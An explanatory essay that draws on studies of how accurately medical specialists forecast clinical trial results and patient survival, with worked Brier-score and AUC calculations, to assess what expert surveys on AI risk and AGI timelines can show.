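# What the record of expert forecasts in medicine implies for surveys of experts on AI risk

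## What an expert forecast is and how it is scored

An expert forecast is a specialist's numerical judgment about the future, usually the probability of an event or the year by which it will have happened. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for such numbers by a set procedure. People use it when they must make a decision before the data exist, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of its main subjects. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that policymakers routinely consult experts about new technologies, and recruited their own panel from the people policymakers would be most inclined to ask.

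The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives widely differing estimates. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The panel gives a catastrophe caused by AI a 0.3% chance of happening before the end of 2030 and a 2% chance before the end of 2050. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Extinction is a much narrower event, so the two views differ by more than the gap between the percentages. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, assuming it arrives this century. AGI here means, roughly, a system that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

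Nobody can check these answers yet. In one series of surveys, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2018 report to 2047 in the 2023 report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that there are "no established methods" of making such judgments well.

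Medicine is further along. Researchers there have asked specialists for probabilities, waited for the results, and scored the answers.

### Clinical trials as test questions

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment. Before the trial starts, the investigators name one result, such as survival after a year or a fall in blood pressure, as the primary outcome. The trial usually counts as positive if this outcome shows a statistically significant difference in favor of the new treatment, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce if the treatments were equally good.

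Clinical trials are very well suited to testing forecasters. Investigators enter a closing date and a target number of patients in a public registry, and anyone can later check whether the trial met them. The results are also uncertain, since researchers run trials because they do not know whether the treatment works.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, used the registry this way. They asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probability of a significant primary outcome, of full recruitment, and of closure by the registered date. Later they coded each event as 1 if it had happened and 0 if not. They settled unclear cases with written rules, which forecasters call resolution criteria. A trial that stopped early because the treatment was working counted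 as 1, and one that stopped early because it looked futile counted as 0. A trial that recruited 99% of its target counted as 0 for full recruitment.

Events in trials also have base rates, which are how often events of the same kind have happened before. Benjamin and colleagues put the base rate of a positive primary outcome at 48.3%, based on published figures for how often treatments pass from one phase of testing to the next. They found the other two base rates by counting comparable trials. Of 8,093 trials, 54.0% recruited in full, and of 7,327, only 27.3% closed on time.

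A yes-or-no result is a crude measure of whether a treatment works, because a small trial can miss statistical significance even when the treatment is effective. The forecaster therefore has to consider the trial's size as well as the drug.

### The Brier score

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 40% chance of surviving two weeks. The patient survives. Was the doctor right? Chu, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, raise this puzzle and note that weather forecasters have the same trouble with a 40% chance of rain. Weather forecasters deal with it by using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

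Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given in each forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table gives the scores for five invented forecasts that a trial will be positive.

| Trial | Forecast (p) | Result (o) | Gap (p − o) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
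| 2 | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.14, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.228. More than half of the total comes from trial 5, where the forecaster gave 80% to an outcome that did not happen. If the forecaster had said 95%, the score would have risen to about 0.28.

We can judge the score of 0.228 by comparing it with what someone with no special knowledge would score. A person who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25, because the gap is 0.5 whether or not the event happens, and 0.5² is 0.25. A person who picks each probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1 does worse, scoring about 0.33 on average. The average squared gap is the integral of p² from 0 to 1 for events that do not happen and the integral of (1 − p)² over the same range for events that do,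 and both equal 1/3.

A better way of knowing nothing in particular is to give the base rate every time. Say that a share b of the events happen and the forecaster always answers b. Each event that happens costs (1 − b)² and each one that does not costs b², so the average is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

Two of the five trials in the table were positive. A constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the invented forecaster's 0.228 is only slightly better.

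The quantity b(1 − b) is largest, at 0.25, when b is one half, and it shrinks as events become rarer or more common. For an event that happens 1% of the time it is about 0.01, so a low score on rare events is weak evidence of skill. Chu and colleagues found only two studies that had applied the Brier score to clinicians' predictions of survival, and they took the mean scores, 0.22 and 0.24, to be slightly better than chance. Both are better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score, but if a third of the patients in such a study had died, a constant forecast of one third would also have scored 0.22.

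In practice the forecaster knows only the base rate of past events, and the rate for new events may differ. If the constant answer is c and the true share is b, the score becomes b(1 − b) + (c − b)². In Benjamin and colleagues' data on closing dates, 27.3% of past trials had closed on time, but only 13.4% did in their own sample of 536. A constant forecast of 27.3% therefore scores 0.116 + 0.019, or about 0.14, the figure they report for this benchmark. Although this base rate was about twice the true share, using it was still much better than answering 50%.

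The same algebra shows why the gap is squared. Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the number they report. The expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. If the gap were not squared, someone who believes 70% would do best to answer 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest answers a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie prizes to rules of this kind.

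### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination in a single number. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

A forecaster can be perfect at either calibration or telling successes from failures and still do badly at the other, as two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, show. Each forecasts the same ten trials, of which four turn out positive. Ana answers 40% every time. Her calibration is perfect, since 40% of the trials were positive, but her forecasts don't distinguish the trials that succeed from those that fail. Ben answers 95% for the four trials that succeed and 85% for the six that fail. He ranks every success above every failure, but his probabilities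 are far too high overall.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Ana's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Ben's is 1, which is perfect. The table of five trials gives six pairs of one event that happened and one that did not. The forecaster put five of them in the right order, for an AUC of 0.83.

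On the Brier score Ana wins easily, with 0.24 against Ben's 0.43. A standard breakdown shows where the numbers come from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, so it grows as the forecaster separates the events better. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Ben's is 0.4345 − 0.24 + 0.24. Resolution in this sense is unrelated to resolution criteria but closely related to discrimination, and some authors call discrimination "resolution". For example, the instructions to language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) list calibration and resolution as the two components of the score.

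Ben is arguably the more useful of the two, despite his score. Reading his 95% as "yes" and his 85% as "no" would give perfect forecasts, although working this out requires a record of his past forecasts with known results. No such relabeling would make Ana's forecasts more informative.

Measuring a person's calibration also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single forecast cannot show whether the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Each investigator in Benjamin and colleagues' study gave only one forecast per event, so the results describe how accurate the investigators were as a group but can't reliably show how accurate any one of them was.

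### Three surveys about AI

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2023, 2,778 of them answered. Each respondent sees only some of the topics, and Grace and colleagues give random groups different wordings of the same question to measure framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording alone.

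The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They forecast risks to humanity over several stages, with four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

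The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks the same people five or six questions a month. At the time of its first report, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants see resolution criteria and past data before they answer, and they write out their reasons.

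These studies and the medical ones differ a good deal in how much effort experts put into their answers. Benjamin and colleagues designed their survey to take no more than five minutes and did not pay respondents. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. According to Murphy and colleagues, ESPAI pays experts to take part but does not reward accuracy.

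Survey results depend on who replies. In the medical study, 16.7% of the investigators did. For LEAP, 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list completed a survey, as did 96 of the 881 on the policy list. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement for directing resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of the people invited. They defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When they gave these respondents less weight to match the invitation list, the overall results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers recorded.

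### How a trial differs from an AI catastrophe

Investigators register thousands of trials on similar terms, so a forecaster who gets one wrong can forecast another hundred. Some AI questions also recur, such as what score the best model will reach on a given test by a given date, but the arrival of AGI or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would not be a repeated event.

Forecasts about AI also take longer to check than forecasts in medicine, though medicine is slower than one might expect. Benjamin and colleagues began looking for trials in 2013, and by June 2019 they had primary outcomes for 104 of the 740 trials whose investigators had answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes about three years after the XPT ended, all of them short-term. The questions that matter most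 to AI policy run to 2050 or 2100.

Many of them are also conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Progress cannot be both slow and rapid, so at least one of these forecasts can never be checked against an outcome.

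There is also no registry to settle whether AGI has arrived. LEAP resolves its question by a vote, counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

Someone forecasting a clinical trial can start from the results of several thousand earlier trials. There are no earlier cases of an AI catastrophe, so the forecaster has to choose something else to count, such as past technologies, past pandemics, or every five-year period in recorded history. These choices give very different starting points.

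## How well medical specialists predict trial results

Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists who specialized in genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer to each forecast five ongoing trials in their own subspecialty. For each trial, the oncologists gave the probability that it would be positive on its primary outcome. The paper, *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, appeared online in 2020 and in print in January 2021.

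The oncologists gave the trials an average 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% were positive. They estimated the overall success rate fairly well but could barely tell which trials would succeed, with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Their mean individual Brier score was 0.29, better than the 0.33 expected from random probabilities but worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist and one of the researchers, says in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial* that the experts would have done better to abstain. He adds that stronger incentives for accuracy might have changed the result.

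How can people get the average nearly right and still lose to someone who always answers 50%? Suppose the forecasts have a mean of m and a variance of v, and are unrelated to the results, which an AUC of 0.52 comes close to implying. If a share b of the trials are positive, the expected score is

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (m − b)² + v

The first term is 0.24 and the second is (0.34 − 0.40)², or about 0.004. To reach 0.29, v has to be about 0.046, a standard deviation of a little over 20 percentage points. If all 137 oncologists had answered 34% for every trial, they would have scored 0.244, slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%. They scored worse because they varied their forecasts between trials they couldn't tell apart. The trials they thought likely to succeed therefore did so about as often as the ones they thought unlikely to, so their calibration was poor even though their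 average forecast was accurate.

Even the accurate average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only 15 trials, five in each of three subspecialties. Six of them, or 40%, succeeded. (McGill University's January 2018 notice, *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?*, mentions "more than a dozen" trials in what appears to be the same research before publication.) With 15 trials, the standard error is √(0.24/15), or about 13 percentage points, so a long-run success rate of 25% or 55% would also fit the data. The notice describes the forecasts as too pessimistic, if anything, but the gap between the average forecast of 34% and the success rate of 40% amounts to less than one trial in 15.

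### Where the benchmark of 0.19 comes from

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the oncologists with an algorithm trained on base rates, which scored 0.19. That score seems too good at first, because no constant forecast can score better than 0.24 when 40% of results are positive.

The algorithm probably gave different trials different probabilities, for example by using a separate base rate for each type of cancer. In the breakdown of the Brier score, its resolution must have exceeded its calibration error by 0.05. If it had sorted the trials into two equal groups with success rates of about 62% and 18%, and forecast those rates, it would have scored 0.19. Sorting by subspecialty could have given a similar score. If four of the five trials had succeeded in one subspecialty and one of five in each of the other two, forecasts of 80%, 20% and 20% would have scored 0.16. If three, two and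 one had succeeded, forecasts of 60%, 40% and 20% would have scored 0.21. An algorithm could therefore score near 0.19 without any information about the individual drugs, though with only 15 trials it would also need some luck.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers averaged over forecasts instead of trials. This would have given more weight to subspecialties with more oncologists, and the effective share of positive results may then have been lower than 40%. A constant forecast scores about 0.19 when a quarter or three quarters of the results are positive. For example, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tests AI forecasts of whether large late-stage cancer trials run to completion, reports a completion rate of 75% and a score of 0.193 for the base-rate forecast. But the phrase "trained on base rates" suggests separate rates, so the first explanation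 seems more likely.

### Later forecasts of cancer trials

Another group of cancer specialists did much better. For *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023), Doussau, Kane and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts of 25 ongoing trials from 148 experts on breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. The AUC was 0.70 for the experts who answered without preparation and 0.73 for those who first did a short training exercise. Their Brier scores were 0.22 and 0.21, and their calibration error was 0.01. The researchers called this ability to anticipate positive trials unexpected. In the interview with The ASCO Post, Kimmelman had mentioned an unpublished study showing "surprisingly high skill," which was probably this one.

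An AUC of 0.70 is modest. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of surgeons' predictions, uses the conventional labels of "acceptable" for an AUC of 0.7, "excellent" for 0.8 and "outstanding" for 0.9.

A Brier score of 0.22 is harder to judge. It is better than 0.25, as the researchers point out, but as with doctors' survival predictions, a constant forecast could have matched it, depending on the overall success rate. The AUC doesn't depend on the success rate in this way, so it is the better measure for comparing the two groups of cancer experts.

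### Three trials in neurology

*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the results of three major trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis (MS) and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), all due to close within six months. The experts forecast the primary outcome in both the placebo group and the treatment group, not just the probability of success.

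An ordered Brier score measured the accuracy of the averaged forecasts. It divides the possible results into ordered ranges, compares the forecast with the actual result at each boundary between ranges, and averages the squared gaps, so a near miss is penalized less than a large error. The benchmark was a noncommittal forecast.

| Trial | Experts' averaged forecast | Noncommittal forecast |
|---|---|---|
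| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| MS | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The experts did far worse than the benchmark on stroke and about as well as the benchmark on the other two. Scores of this kind cannot be compared with the yes-or-no scores for cancer, or even between trials. If a forecaster gives each of four ranges a 25% chance, the score is 0.29 when the result falls in an end range and 0.13 when it falls in a middle one, although the forecaster knew equally little in both cases.

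The experts were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the result, but only 44% of the experts gave ranges that did. Only 18% of the experts did better than the noncommittal forecast.

All of this evidence comes from three results. A single surprise in the stroke trial would have lowered the score of every expert who forecast it, so the low percentages should not be counted as dozens of separate failures. *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* reports an interval of 0.340 to 0.340 around the experts' stroke score. An interval that narrow can only reflect variation among the experts, because one trial is not enough to tell how well the same people would predict the next one.

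### How much 15 trials can show

The oncologists' AUC of 0.52 and the later group's 0.70 look like different findings, but the small number of trials makes both figures imprecise.

With 6 positive trials and 9 others, the AUC is calculated from 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of one positive trial and one other, and each positive trial is in 9 of them. Moving one positive trial from the top of a panel's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 9/54, or 0.17, which is almost as large as the difference between the two studies' AUCs.

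For forecasts with no ability to tell trials apart, the standard error of the AUC is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m is the number of positive trials and n the number of others. For the oncologist study this gives √(16/648), which is 0.157, or about 0.16. For 25 trials of which 10 are positive, it gives √(26/1800), or 0.12. Doussau and colleagues' abstract does not give the number of positive trials. If there were only 5, the standard error would be 0.15. The table assumes that 40% are positive.

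| Trials | Positive | Standard error | Range containing 95% of AUCs when there is no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 240 | 96 | 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.52 is 0.18, with a standard error of √(0.157² + 0.120²), or about 0.20. The difference is slightly smaller than one standard error, so chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

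This calculation assumes one forecast per trial. The two AUCs describe many experts, whose random errors partly cancel out, and the benefit is larger when their forecasts are less similar. If any two experts' forecasts correlate at 0.3 across trials and are normally distributed, a very large panel would lower the standard error to about 0.08 for 15 trials and about 0.06 for 25. Adding more experts would not lower it further, because their shared error would remain. On these assumptions, the gap between the studies is about 1.7 standard errors, which is more suggestive but still below the usual threshold of two. The gap would be hard to attribute to chance only if the experts barely agreed with one another.

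The results don't clearly conflict. The oncologist study is compatible with either no skill or moderate skill, and the later cancer study makes moderate skill more likely but not certain. The two AUCs that Doussau and colleagues report provide little confirmation of each other, since both groups forecast trials from the same set of 25.

The published intervals are consistent with this. In the oncologist study, the 95% interval for the mean individual Brier score runs from 0.28 to 0.33. The interval for the pooled forecast runs from 0.16 to 0.36, about four times as wide, probably because it averages over only 15 trials, while the first averages over 137 individuals. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey of lead investigators, each person forecast only their own trial, so there were as many trials as forecasts. With 104 results, the AUC was 0.76, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.85. The formula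 gives a margin of 0.11 on either side, close to the published one.

Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023), in *Predicting clinical trial results*, reviewed five of these forecasting studies. They concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, but that expert forecasts often contain a "signal" about which trials will be positive. The AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 support the conclusion about a signal, although neither was calculated from a large number of trials.

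A designer who wants to know whether a panel has any skill should therefore spend money on more questions before more experts. When 40% of trials are positive, it takes about 140 trials to bring the standard error down to 0.05. Asking about that many trials is now fairly practical. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that generates questions from trial registries and runs four forecasting challenges a year, open to anyone. One of its first test sets covers 240 trials.

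### Why trials are hard to predict

Uncertainty about which treatment is better is both a reason to run a trial and an ethical requirement for running one. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) calls this requirement the uncertainty principle. Doctors should enroll patients only if the uncertainty is substantial, because otherwise they would knowingly give some patients the worse treatment.

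Under the version of the uncertainty requirement called clinical equipoise, a doctor who prefers one treatment may still enroll patients as long as the expert community is uncertain. A field can be evenly divided even when many of its members hold firm opinions, which may be part of the reason the oncologists' forecasts were so spread out.

Djulbegovic and colleagues reasoned that if researchers follow the rule, new treatments should win about as often as they lose. They tested this on 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. They used only groups of trials tracked from the start, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. New treatments did better slightly more than half the time, and few were much better. On average, the odds or rate of a bad primary outcome was about 9% lower with the new treatment. The success rate had not changed over half a century,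 even though medical knowledge had grown. One explanation is that a successful treatment becomes the standard that the next one has to beat.

The figure of one half comes from only 743 trials, which were less than 1% of all randomized trials and had no commercial sponsors. The review cites an earlier analysis of published trials, in which new treatments came out ahead in 56% of trials with government or nonprofit sponsors and 74% of those with commercial sponsors. Some of that gap may reflect which results companies published. Still, if the two kinds of trial were equally common, someone predicting results from the type of sponsor alone would have an AUC of about 0.60 in that sample, higher than the oncologists' 0.52.

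Calling a treatment "better" is also a weaker claim than calling its trial positive. HealthDay reported on an earlier study of cancer trials by Djulbegovic and colleagues, in which 30% of the trials had statistically significant results and 80% of those favored the new treatment, so 24% of all the trials were significantly positive. When the original researchers weighed benefits against harms, they preferred the new treatment in 41% of comparisons. The study put the success rate for new cancer treatments at 25% to 50%. A forecaster who knew that new treatments turn out better about half the time, and so gave a 50% chance of a significantly positive result, could be too high by a factor of two.

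Selecting uncertain cases for trials limits how well anyone can predict the results, however much they know. A forecaster who knew the exact probability of success for every trial would have an AUC of 0.83 if those probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If researchers dropped the treatments that looked hopeless and adopted the obvious winners without a trial, the remaining probabilities might run from 20% to 60%, and the same forecaster's AUC would be only 0.64. With a range of 30% to 50%, it would be 0.57. Experts may have already applied much of their knowledge in deciding which trials to run, so a low AUC on those trials need not mean they know little about medicine.

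The other difficulty is that a trial is a noisy measurement. *Underperformance of Contemporary Phase III Oncology Trials and Strategies for Improvement* estimates the number of false positives and false negatives among 362 industry-sponsored cancer trials. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new treatments work, a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time, and 2.5% of trials of useless treatments come out positive by chance. About 41% of trials would then be positive. Even a forecaster who knew for certain which treatments work could do no better than an AUC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.09.

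Doctors do better when patients have not been chosen because their outcomes are uncertain. In *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, surgeons and anesthetists made 919 predictions of whether 482 patients would die within a year. They overestimated the risk of death, but they distinguished patients who died from those who survived with an AUC of 0.715 (interval 0.679 to 0.750). These patients had not been chosen for uncertainty, and some were clearly much sicker than others. The estimate is also far more precise than those for trials because it rests on hundreds of outcomes.

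The accuracy of a forecast can depend as much on the question asked about a trial as on who makes the forecast. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, the AI model Claude reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 when predicting whether trials in a sample of 150 would be completed, which is very different from predicting whether the treatments would work. On questions about treatment effects, Wang and colleagues found that simple statistical methods were competitive with language models and sometimes better.

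### How survey designers choose AI questions

No ethical rule limits AI surveys to questions that experts are unsure about. Designers have reasons to avoid obvious questions, which waste the panel's time and reveal little, but they also choose questions because policymakers care about the answer or because someone will publish the data needed to settle it. AI survey questions are therefore selected less strictly for uncertainty than medical trials are, and how strictly depends on the type of question.

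The same panel, with the same understanding of AI, could look unskilled or excellent depending on how a survey's designer chooses the questions. A survey might ask whether the best AI model will pass a given score by a given date. If the designer sets the score where informed people think the chances are about even, the question resembles a clinical trial, and even a good forecaster will have trouble beating 50%. If the designer sets several scores, from nearly certain to very unlikely, forecasters can earn a high AUC just by knowing that low scores are easier to reach than high ones.

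Comparing Brier scores across question sets is misleading when the questions differ in difficulty. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published scores of 0.121 for members of the public and 0.096 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of general forecasting questions. The oncologists scored 0.29 on trials in their own specialty. Many of the general questions were probably much easier, so the gap doesn't show that the public understands world events better than oncologists understand cancer.

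The medical record is therefore a reason for some suspicion when a panel on AI reports a good score without a benchmark for the same questions, but not for predicting that AI experts will be unable to tell which events will happen. Survey designers can address that suspicion by fixing the thresholds in advance, keeping some questions that look easy, and publishing what a simple forecast would have scored on the same questions.

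The shortage of results is worse for AI than for medicine. Even if all 38 XPT questions with known outcomes had been yes-or-no questions and 40% had resolved yes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 would have been about 0.10. AI questions are also less independent than trials. A lung cancer drug can fail without affecting a trial in colorectal cancer, but rapid general progress in AI can resolve many questions in the same direction at once. If the scores on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 38 scores is about as precise as the average of eight independent ones.

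Questions about catastrophes differ most from the medical case. Survey designers include them because the stakes are high, and the median answers are often a few percent or less, so experts do not see the odds as even. Calculating an AUC also requires at least one event that happened and one that did not. If a panel gives probabilities for ten catastrophes and none occurs, it has no AUC because there are no pairs to compare.

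## Asking people about their own projects

The specialists in the cancer and neurology studies mostly forecast other people's trials. An investigator who runs a trial knows more about it, but also has more reason to hope it goes well. Benjamin and colleagues collected forecasts from 740 lead investigators, and the table compares those forecasts with what happened.

| Event | Trials with known results | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast | AUC |
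|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Closure by the registered date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, especially on-time closure. Their score of 0.52 for on-time closure is about twice as bad as the score for answering 50% every time. Answering 27.3%, the base rate, every time would have scored 0.14. Even that base rate was probably too high, because Benjamin and colleagues counted only trials with a recorded completion date, which left out overdue trials that were still running.

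A third of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of closing on time. Of the trials whose investigators thought on-time closure more likely than not, 14% closed on time, hardly more than for trials in general.

The investigators were much better at telling which trials would have a positive result than which would close on time. If their optimism was steady, someone else could correct for it by subtracting the average overestimate from every forecast, which lowers the Brier score by the square of that overestimate. For positive results, the overestimate was 16.3 percentage points, so the score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.22. The best possible constant forecast would have scored 0.245, so the corrected forecasts would contain some useful information about the treatments. For on-time closure, the same correction would lower the score from 0.52 to about 0.17. That is still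 worse than a constant forecast of 27.3%, so the investigators knew almost nothing useful about their schedules.

Some of the ranking ability may not have come from inside knowledge. The 104 trials had between 10 and 2,000 patients and tested drugs, supplements and behavioral programs, among other things, so an outsider might have guessed that some kinds of trial were more likely to succeed. The oncologists with an AUC of 0.52 had to rank trials within a single subspecialty, which is harder.

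It is also unclear how much of the optimism came from having a stake in the trial. Some of the experts in the neurology study were co-investigators in the trials they forecast, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the study did not find them more optimistic about the treatments than the independent experts. This is weak evidence because the study covered only three trials. The lead investigators may also have wanted to sound confident, or may have put little effort into a five-minute email survey. At least 94% of their answers to each question were round numbers or simple fractions.

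Some of the investigators may have misunderstood the statistics, since 22% of them put their chance of success at 90% or more. Investigators often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for. Even if the treatment has that effect, such a trial fails one time in five, so a forecast above 80% is rarely justified.

The 16.7% of investigators who replied had publication records and trials much like those of a sample of 100 who did not, which slightly reduces the concern that they were unrepresentative. The missing trial results may matter more. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that trials with reported results were more often positive than the rest. If so, the investigators were even more overoptimistic than the table suggests.

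### Doctors and their dying patients

Doctors usually gain nothing financially from how long a dying patient lives, but they often know the patient and may hope for more time. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont collected survival estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients entering hospice care. Only 20% of the estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3.

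Doctors who had known the patient longer gave less accurate estimates. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned patients to doctors at random, but it counts against the idea that closeness makes a forecaster more accurate.

Later studies have mostly found errors in the same direction, though often smaller. Chu and colleagues report that doctors' estimates in the literature range from half to six times the actual survival time. In a Japanese study of 2,036 patients with advanced cancer, 45% of the estimates were too long, 35% were within a third of the actual time and 20% were too short. The estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with actual survival, so these doctors, like the trial investigators, had a fair idea of which patients would live longer but tended to overestimate how long they would live. Chu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether experience or seniority makes estimates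 more accurate.

Doctors don't always err towards optimism, though. When oncologists in an American study estimated 263 patients' chances of surviving two years, 26% of the forecasts were clearly too pessimistic and only 12% clearly too optimistic. The surgeons and anesthetists who forecast deaths after amputation also erred towards pessimism. A survey designer who assumed that doctors are always too optimistic and corrected for it would have made both sets of forecasts worse.

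### Optimism in trial plans

Researchers have also looked for optimism in trial plans. Before a trial starts, the investigators assume how large the treatment's effect will be and use that figure to calculate how many patients they need. In *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues compared these assumptions with the results of large cancer trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute and published between 2007 and 2017.

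The 108 trials used the hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or other bad events under the new treatment divided by the rate under the comparison. A ratio below 1 favors the new treatment. In the median trial, the observed ratio was 1.26 times the planned one. If the planned ratio was 0.70, meaning a 30% lower death rate, the observed ratio would be about 0.88, or 12% lower. Only 22% of the trials found a significant benefit, and in 77% the researchers gave no reason for the effect size they had assumed.

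Does this show that the investigators believed their assumptions? Benjamin and colleagues point out that an unrealistically large effect in a plan might instead reflect realism about recruitment. The number of patients needed depends very strongly on the assumed effect. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

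Events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

where HR is the assumed hazard ratio and an event is, for example, a death. A ratio of 0.70 requires about 250 events. A ratio of 0.88 requires about 1,900. An investigator who can only recruit enough patients for 250 events therefore has a good reason to write 0.70 in the plan, whatever they privately expect.

But the same investigator, asked directly for the chance of a positive result, should give a low number, because a trial with 250 events has only about a 17% chance of reaching significance if the true ratio is 0.88. Feasibility can explain optimistic plans, but it can't explain why investigators who gave probabilities in a survey expected 60% of their trials to be positive when 43% were. They also overestimated recruitment by 36 percentage points.

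An AI company's published target date for a new system, like the effect size in a trial plan, may not be a forecast. The company may have chosen it to attract investors or to keep its staff working quickly, so a survey should ask separately for the official target and for the respondent's own probability of meeting it.

### Defenses of optimism

In *The Research Optimist's Defense*, Benjamin and Kimmelman consider five arguments for not worrying about unrealistic optimism in clinical research. They find some merit in each, but not enough to remove the moral concern when a whole research community is too optimistic. The evidence from trials is relevant to all five arguments.

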